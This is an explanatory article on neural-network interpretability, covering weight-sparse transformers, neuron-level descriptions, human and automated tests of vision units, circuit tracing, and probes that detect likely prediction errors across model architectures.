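The models were trained on Python code, and most had eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, the program kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

Suppose, with exaggerated step sizes, that a matrix has four weights and only two may be nonzero. If a training step leaves them at 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.5 and sets the other two to zero. The next step still updates all four. If it produces 0.8, −0.2, 0.25 and 0, the program keeps 0.8 and 0.25. The third connection has replaced the second, so training determines which connections remain as well as how strong they are.

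The researchers gradually lowered the limit on non-zero weights over the first half of training. They also kept only the largest quarter of the values in most places where a layer reads, computes or writes them, and set the rest to zero. They added a separate dense table with a score for every pair of tokens, so the sparse weights didn't have to store which token usually follows which.

### Cutting a network down to a circuit

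Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the sparse networks were easier to understand. In each, the model reads some Python and chooses between two continuations. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. Every node (a unit, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes) had an on-off switch. A node switched off stayed at its average value over the training data, so it carried no information about the current input. The pruning program adjusted the switches to lower the sum of the task loss and the size of the circuit. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86.

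The measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the remaining circuit, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes that are still on. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. Switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

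Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from how the edges were counted. The pruning program removes nodes, not individual edges, so if ten nodes feed ten others in a dense network, the circuit has 100 edges even if only five matter. In a sparse network, most of the unimportant edges are already zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edges is also only a rough guide to whether a person can understand a circuit, so they worked out three simple-looking circuits by hand, which took about a day each.

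### Closing a string

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early feedforward layer computes two values at each token. One, a quote detector, is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

Nine layers later, a single attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) finishes the computation. It uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. At the position where the string should end, the query is a positive constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark and copies that mark's type.

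As an invented example, suppose the string and the code before it have ten tokens, and the scaled comparison is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the other nine. The attention weight on the opening mark is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If the type value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98. A positive output raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative output raises the logit for a single mark.

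This completely explains how the model does the task in terms of individual weights, but it doesn't completely explain the parts involved. The two units and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9. Some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others didn't.

### Counting brackets, and a predicted failure

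In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. It uses a method that takes less computation than keeping track of which brackets are still open, which is how a person would do it.

One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head gives equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A later head predicts two closing brackets if this share exceeds a threshold.

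Anyone who knows this can work out how to fool the model. Suppose the threshold is 0.07, a number invented for the example.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets (wrong) |
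| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the real model. The long lists caused errors in the whole network, not just the pruned circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had observed. The dense models' errors also suggest that they may use a similar method, which people could read only in the sparse model.

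The bracket circuit is less self-contained than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could have found either this circuit or their third one without already knowing which task to look for. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigned the variable's value, then uses the name to find that place again later.

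### The price

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Better software could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones or as capable as the best models. They also had trouble keeping the networks interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in the most optimistic case, a complicated behaviour in a capable model would have a huge circuit.

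The circuit comparison therefore matched the two kinds of model on performance but not on computation. Among models of the same total size, those allowed fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions.

Widening the networks while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both their ability and their interpretability. In a wider network, each unit has fewer non-zero weights on average. For example, a million non-zero weights come to 100 per unit in a network of 10,000 units, and 10 per unit in a network of 100,000. There are also many more possible ways to wire the larger network.

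This goes against the simple view that bigger networks are harder to understand. The total number of parameters rose, but each unit had fewer connections and could specialise more. More training data, which is also part of scale, had the opposite effect. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of the two networks at each layer. Then they took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the channel for the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on colons and new lines had a weaker effect. The researchers describe this part as preliminary.

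### What one weight does

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but it may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover a weight's role across all of a model's training text.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function. For example, a rule might be that the weight matters when the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters.

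To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight at every position, then restored it only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0040. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0006, the rule recovers 85% of the effect. If restoring it at all other positions leaves an increase of 0.0036, those positions account for 10%. The score is the lower of 85% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this rule scores 85%, above the pass mark of 75%. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions failed automatically, because a rule that always applies would recover the full effect without explaining anything.

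The strictest version of the test used ten more samples of text that the language model hadn't seen. The percentages are shares of the *non-zero* weights that the researchers sampled from the feedforward layers.

| Network | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
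| Dense, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori trained the two story models with the same architecture and on the same texts, so they give the cleanest comparison. The sparse model keeps only about 2% of its weights, so it has far fewer left to explain, although the dense model has more with a reliable description. Of every 10,000 weights in the dense model, about 150 have such a description and 9,850 don't. In the sparse model, 9,800 are zero and need no description, about 19 have one, and about 181 don't.

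The sparse models did better than the dense ones even among weights with effects of similar size, so the small effect of each dense weight can't be the whole reason for the gap. But a passing rule describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes, and most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no passing rule.

### Are dense networks tangled at all?

All this work assumes that ordinary networks are tangled. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they mostly aren't. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and had earlier helped establish the opposite view.

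The most famous polysemantic unit, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks that cats and cars share a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later revised the essay to clarify that the unit does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

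According to Cammarata, most apparent mixtures arise when a unit starts with one meaning and develops related ones from it. One language-model unit began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit would probably call it a random mixture.

In his image experiments, almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he adopted design improvements that engineers had introduced for other reasons, 99% to 100% of the last-layer units were, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Units in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as one unit for all cars where a larger network had several, but they didn't mix unrelated things. Under superposition, one would expect more mixing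 when units are scarce. These results suggest that InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret because of its design, not its size.

Cammarata's headline figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in which about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's output. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

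The 90% figure is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because it counts each unit's two poles separately. In the toy example above, the second unit is positive for cars and negative for trees, and the first is positive only for cats. Three of the four poles therefore respond to a single concept, even though the two units store three concepts in superposition. The share would fall with many more concepts than units, so 90% is still evidence against heavy superposition, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

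The 90% figure is also hard to compare with older ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times gives a better comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 units from GPT-2 XL itself. That network didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole difference comes from better tools and different standards, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

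### Testing the claim about single units

Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic measurements of a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of unit activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on a small number of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

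AI agents then wrote descriptions of what each unit does. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the unit fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and the same accuracy would be less impressive for a rare concept. If a unit fires on 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. A more demanding test replaced the unit's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the unit. The agents could also write text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some units are polysemantic.

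In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a unit contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Each time a feedforward unit fires, it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total at that position. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely.

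Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved units' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread over many units, as earlier researchers had said, but the units involved were usually related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single units to detect harmful text. The units did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

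Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The definition matters because a unit such as the John unit has two meanings by one standard and one by another. Nanda also doubts that descriptions of units can guarantee a complete explanation. A unit that reliably detects pointed objects could still have a quite different effect when combined with another unit.

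Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays two harsher judgments from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Potts made his remark before Goodfire published its measurements, which address part of his criticism. Hilton's figure doesn't really conflict with Cammarata's, because naming what a unit responds to is a small part of knowing how billions of weights produce an answer.

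The test material could matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, or for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, which rarely happens with ordinary text.

The results for single weights show how both sides could be largely right. Every unit in a dense network might have one clear meaning but take its input from thousands of others. A person could then name all the units and still be unable to follow how they work together, because every output would depend on a vast number of small contributions. The low scores for dense networks in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test are consistent with this, as is the sixteenfold difference in circuit size. But the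 models differ too much for a firm conclusion. Pythia-70m is old and tiny, and Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower units that are easier to recognise.

### Where the limit on weights belongs

Which factor the sparse transformers count against depends on what kind of change the limit on nonzero weights is. Gao and colleagues describe part of the limit under architecture and part under optimisation.

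Sparsity could be classed as part of the architecture because researchers choose the number of non-zero weights in advance, just as they choose the number of layers, and the finished network has few connections. But they don't decide before training which connections will survive, and the same initial plan could be used to train either a dense network or a sparse one.

Gao and colleagues' training program computes the usual next-token loss, updates the weights, and then sets the small ones to zero in a separate step. The limit on non-zero weights is therefore best classed as part of the training procedure, although the cap on activations and some other adjustments did change the architecture. Adding a penalty to the loss for each non-zero weight would instead make the limit part of the objective. Sheppard and colleagues did something similar with their compression error.

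The small circuits suggest that a transformer can be made more readable without a change to its architecture. Every sparse network is also a possible setting of the weights in a dense network of the same shape, with most of them at zero. The ordinary design therefore allows the readable solutions, but ordinary training doesn't reach them, because at a given size they predict the next token less well. The objective rewards only prediction, so training uses every connection that helps.

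Interpretability seems to depend on the number of connections per unit. In the experiment with wider networks, it improved while the number of non-zero weights stayed the same and the total size grew. This counts against calling the limit on non-zero weights a reduction in scale, even though the limit leaves fewer working parameters.

Sparsity can also come after training, when architecture, objective and procedure have all done their work. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a matrix W from a finished dense model and approximated it by the product of two sparse matrices:

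W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a new unit with few incoming and outgoing connections. On GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than circuits from rival methods that reproduced the model equally well. Rewriting W exactly as a product of two dense matrices didn't bring the same benefit, so the sparseness was responsible. In the larger models, the researchers replaced only one matrix at a time. But the original networks were trained without any limit on their nonzero weights, so dense transformers are hard to trace partly because of the form in which training leaves their weights, and a better tool can change that form without retraining the model.

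## Larger and differently shaped networks

Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers became easier to trace as they grew wider. The same may not be true of ordinary networks, since they keep nearly all their weights. Researchers have tested ordinary networks of different sizes by measuring how well people, and later AI models, can tell what a single unit responds to.

### Choosing between two images

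Larger networks might be expected to have clearer units, because a network with more units has less need for superposition and networks trained on more images tend to make more human-like decisions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this expectation on nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the 2014 classifier whose units Cammarata re-examined. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned images, and their counterparts of the same design on about a million labelled photographs.

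For each unit, a participant saw nine images that excited it strongly and nine that excited it very little. The participant then chose which of two new images excited the unit more, so someone who guessed would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses covering 767 units, and about 76,000 of them passed the quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. If they either understood a unit or guessed, they would have understood about 60% of the units and guessed right on half of the rest. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to these scores.

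People did worse when the examples were synthetic images, which a program generates to excite a unit as strongly as possible. With these images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored much higher than the ordinary one, and significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. This supports Engstrom and colleagues, who had judged by eye that such training makes synthetic images clearer. People still did better with photographs, even for the adversarially trained network.

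The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were among the most and least exciting in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers call this a slight increase in difficulty, although in a collection of a million images, 10,000 would excite a unit more than an image at the 99th percentile. Still, the drop suggests that people had learned to recognise the images that excite a unit most without being able to predict its responses to more ordinary ones.

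### Why an old network can rank first

Bau and colleagues had ranked ResNet highest for interpretability and GoogLeNet near the bottom, and they suggested that deeper networks are easier to interpret. A longer version of their study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), added DenseNet, another deep network, which ranked second to ResNet. These rankings seem to contradict the later finding that no network beat GoogLeNet.

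Network Dissection counted how many distinct concepts had a detector in a network's last convolutional layer, while the two-image task measured the average clarity of units drawn from many layers. A large layer can have detectors for more concepts than a small one even if a smaller share of its units are clear.

The longer study also divided each count by the number of units in the layer, and by that measure VGG came first instead of ResNet. The researchers preferred the plain count because it reflects how varied a network's concepts are, but that count is a poor guide to whether a typical unit is easy to understand.

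Participants in the two-image task could also recognise a pattern that Network Dissection had no label for. When human raters judged descriptions of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 91% of votes on human-written descriptions were positive, compared with 71% of votes on Network Dissection's labels.

### Guessing by elimination

The two-image task inflates scores more for some networks than for others. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the images that excite a unit most with ones from the middle of its range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the image that resembled the examples that excited the unit least.

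In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and this vision transformer scored 80%. Subtracting each network's own baseline puts the transformer ahead by three or four points, even though it is larger. The claim that newer networks are slightly worse than GoogLeNet rests on differences of about this size, so it's safer to conclude that the study found no clear effect of scale.

Colin and colleagues designed a task that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong image. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, since single units might respond to several concepts. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature, then clicked on the place in a new photograph where it should respond. A click on a spot with the photograph's average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. For instance, if the average lies at the 60th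 percentile of the pixels, a click at the 90th scores 50 + 50 × (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 87.5. In other trials, people described a feature, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions were.

| Network | Size | Learned from | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Small | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Base | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Base | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
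| DINOv3 | Base | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Base | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Base | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The two networks trained on labels give the best comparison of sizes, and the larger one did better on both measures. They were practically equal on a third measure, how well the descriptions fitted the images (0.274 and 0.273). This comparison gives no sign that size hurts, though a single pair of networks is too little evidence to establish a benefit.

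Networks of the same size trained by different methods differed more, by up to 15 points on the location score. All four networks that hadn't learned mainly from labels were harder to interpret than ViT-B. The training objective could explain this, but those networks also learned from far larger collections of images. The researchers also chose the features that mattered most for sorting ImageNet photographs into classes, which probably favours networks trained on labels.

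The strongest predictor of a good score was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image. DINOv3's training objective explicitly encourages this concentration, and DINOv3 scored much better than DINOv2. People's sense of understanding was unreliable, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score.

### Scoring 835 networks without people

Human tests are too expensive for large comparisons. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-image task in 2024. Their program uses a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgments to calculate how much more each new image resembles the exciting examples than the unexciting ones. It then converts the difference between the two images' results into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average probability over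 20 pairs.

The automated scores ranked the nine networks almost as people had, with a correlation of 0.94. The program also predicted which units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and a test with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. In the networks whose units' scores varied most, a group of almost unreadable units lowered the average, while the other units scored about as well as units in other networks.

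More accurate networks are often larger, but they also differ in design, data and training, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. The program also compares images with the least exciting examples, so it can benefit from elimination, as people do.

Tracking one ResNet-50 through training, with its size and design fixed, gave a more direct result. Its score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined while its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a network can become harder to read because it has learned more, even if its number of parameters stays the same.

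### Describing the units of language models

A person can often take in nine photographs at a glance, but needs longer to read the text that activates a language-model unit. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a method that left most of this reading to GPT-4. GPT-4 received passages with the unit's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation. Another copy used only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

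The researchers applied the method to all 307,200 units in the feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Slightly more than 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Others cite 1.7% for the same network, presumably using a lower threshold. OpenAI reported that the method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. In their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say that performance declines steeply as model size increases.

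This trend is some evidence that scale makes each unit more opaque, but the scores depended on the explainer as well as on the network being explained. More capable explainers got higher scores, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. A single short sentence may also be the wrong form of explanation for a unit that does several things.

Atkinson and Feucht describe how the OpenAI researchers checked whether single units were the right thing to explain by searching one layer for mixtures of units that GPT-4 could explain well. Single units in that layer scored an average of 0.147 on a lenient version of the test, while the mixtures averaged 0.718. Part of this improvement comes from choosing mixtures for their high scores. Even so, the layer contained something describable despite the low scores of its single units.

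Later tools have done much better on a much larger network. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues described units in a model with about 35 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 XL. Their tests differed from those used in 2023, so the results can't show that units become clearer with size, but they do show that size didn't make the poor scores of 2023 unavoidable. A fair test would use one modern describer on a series of models that differ only in scale.

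### Tracing one answer

Knowing what units respond to doesn't explain how they work together to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing this. The researchers train a second network to imitate a language model's feedforward layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. This network resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the layers' outputs instead of rebuilding one layer's activations. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

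*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using an imitation with 30 million features. In one example, the prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

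The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the explanation predicted how a specific change inside the model would alter its answer. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some of the failures come from the tool, which shows what information attention moves between positions but not why the model attends to those positions. The imitation is also imperfect. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best imitation chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The researchers had left out tokens that were very easy for the original to predict, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. Agreement also improved when they added features.

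The figure of one quarter is therefore a rough success rate for one method on one model. Without the same estimate for a much smaller model, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to size.

### Harder parts or more parts

Scale could make a network opaque by making each part harder to read, or simply by giving it more parts. The evidence that individual parts get harder to read is weak. Tests with people on image networks found no consistent effect of size, and the decline in the 2023 language-model scores may have had more to do with the explainer than with the parts being explained.

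There is much less doubt that networks with more parts take more work to examine. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing GPT-2 XL would cost about $1.1 million. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. AI models can describe the features much faster, but no person could read all the descriptions.

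As layers get wider, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of units. Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 units each have up to a million connections between them, and with 10,000 units each they have up to 100 million. A researcher who has named all the units in the wider layers, ten times as many, still has up to a hundred times as many possible interactions to understand.

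How much this matters depends on the question. Someone explaining one answer can ignore every inactive feature, and in the imitation networks of Ameisen and colleagues only about a hundred features were active at each token. Even then, the diagram for a short prompt could contain millions of connections. The researchers usually removed nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduced the behaviour they could explain by a fifth. The remaining diagram often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

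Someone who wants to know whether a model would *ever* behave in a certain way can't ignore features that are inactive now, so total size matters far more for that question. The resulting opacity is close to the kind that Creel attributes to scale.

### A signal of likely error

Networks of similar size can also differ in shape, for instance by having many narrow layers or a few wide ones. In the survey of 835 image networks, units in relatively wide layers scored higher, and Zimmermann and colleagues took this as a hint that designers should add width instead of layers. But wide layers may differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as how deep they are in the network.

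*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests the effect of shape in language models. It measures whether a model's internal activations reveal that its next prediction is likely to be wrong, beyond what its stated confidence already shows.

Suppose a model gives its top next token a probability of 0.9 in two sentences. In one, that token is correct and the loss is about 0.11. In the other, the correct token had a probability of only 0.01, and the loss is about 4.6. The top probability is the same in both cases, so a monitor can't use it to detect the mistake, but it could use the activations if they differ consistently between such cases.

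To look for such a difference, Carmichael ran each model on Wikipedia text and recorded the loss at every token. He used the top probability and the length of the activation vector to predict that loss, then marked the tokens where the real loss was higher than predicted. A *probe*, here a simple weighted sum of the activations h in one layer, learned to recognise the marked tokens:

score = w · h + b

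The final measure is the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the losses on new text, after removing what the top probability and vector length explain. It is 0 if the probe adds nothing and 1 if it orders the remaining differences perfectly. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or less as too weak to be a usable signal, because probes trained on too little data or on shuffled labels score in that range.

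The correction lowered the correlation in the smallest GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60% of the apparent signal on average, so most of what the probes had picked up was the model's confidence.

### Three runs with the same layers and heads

Pythia is a family of language models trained with the same text, tokenizer and general method at every size. Carmichael measured eight sizes, plus a second version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text without duplicates.

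| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| 1.4 billion, no duplicates | 24 | 16 | 0.100 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The signal collapsed to about 0.10 in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 in the other six. Size can't explain the collapse, because the signal didn't collapse in the 1-billion-parameter model, which is between two of the affected models in size. The signal also doesn't simply weaken as layers or heads are added, since it didn't collapse in the models with 32 and 36 layers.

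More flexible probes didn't recover a normal signal in the collapsed models, and neither did looking at other layers. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the number of heads, because the Pythia models with 24 layers are exactly those with 16 heads.

There are also very few models. Carmichael calculates a probability of 0.036 for a gap this large, because the two collapsed sizes give the largest gap of the 28 possible pairs. That calculation treats the pair as chosen before the results were known. Two of the 28 pairs have the same number of layers and heads (410 million with 1.4 billion parameters, and 2.8 billion with 6.9 billion), so if the two lowest scores had fallen on a random pair, the chance of such a match would have been 7%. The rerun without duplicates makes an accident in one training run less likely, but it adds no new network shape.

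Changes in the signal during training also complicate an explanation based on architecture alone. Carmichael followed the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models, which have equally long activation vectors, through ten stages of training. At step 256, the earliest stage, their signals were 0.315 and 0.297. Both had fallen below 0.15 by about step 16,000. The smaller model recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246. The larger one recovered briefly around step 64,000, then finished at 0.106.

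Both models improved at predicting text throughout training. The larger one finished with a perplexity of 18.4 and the smaller one with 20.6. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. The design with 24 layers and 16 heads could hold the signal, because the signal appeared before further training removed it. The result may therefore also depend on when training stopped.

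### The same shape with a different signal

Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model all have 32 layers, 32 heads and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Carmichael found a signal of 0.313 in Mistral, 0.240 in Pythia and 0.093 in Llama. Despite their shared dimensions, Mistral had the strongest signal outside the Pythia family and Llama had one of the weakest of any network tested.

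The companies trained these models on different data with different methods, and some finer details of the designs differ, so the comparison can't identify what weakened the signal in Llama. It does show that the number of layers, the number of heads and the width alone don't determine the signal's strength.

In Qwen 2.5 models, a 64-fold increase in size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, made little difference to the signal, which stayed between 0.21 and 0.28. But in the Llama family, the signal fell from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion. Those two models also differ in shape, and possibly in how Meta used larger models to train them.

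The paper's title, which says that architecture determines observability, overstates these results. Carmichael puts it more carefully, saying that configuration matters within one training recipe and that the recipe affects which configurations lose the signal. Architecture and training therefore interact, and neither has a fixed share of the effect. The recipe includes both the data and the training procedure, and no experiment here separates the two.

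The measure also covers only whether a probe can detect likely errors. An engineer could have a probe that predicts errors very well and still not understand why the model makes them. The probe may also pick up information that the model itself never uses.

The result can depend on the text used to train the probe. Qwen 2.5 7B had a signal of 0.255 with a probe trained on Wikipedia text, but −0.029 with one trained on general web text. Healthy and collapsed models are also less clearly separated outside Pythia. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 0.191.

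Losing the signal made less practical difference than the correlations suggest. Carmichael let each monitor flag 20% of tokens and counted any token with above-median loss as an error. The share of all errors that the probe caught and a confidence-based monitor missed was 14.5% for Mistral, 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.9% for the smallest GPT-2. For that GPT-2, random flagging would have caught 13.0%.

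## DiffusionGemma and reasoning written in words

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering a question. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, without the special tools that features and circuits require. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested how much of this readability remains when a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one token at a time.

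### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

In an ordinary transformer, information only moves up through the layers. Attention can carry it to later positions, but not back to earlier layers. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and the program feeds it back in as input.

Suppose a model has 40 layers and each step of a calculation takes ten. The model can do four steps before it has to write something. A problem with 12 steps, each depending on the one before, therefore takes three passes through the network, and the model has to write down the results of the first two passes.

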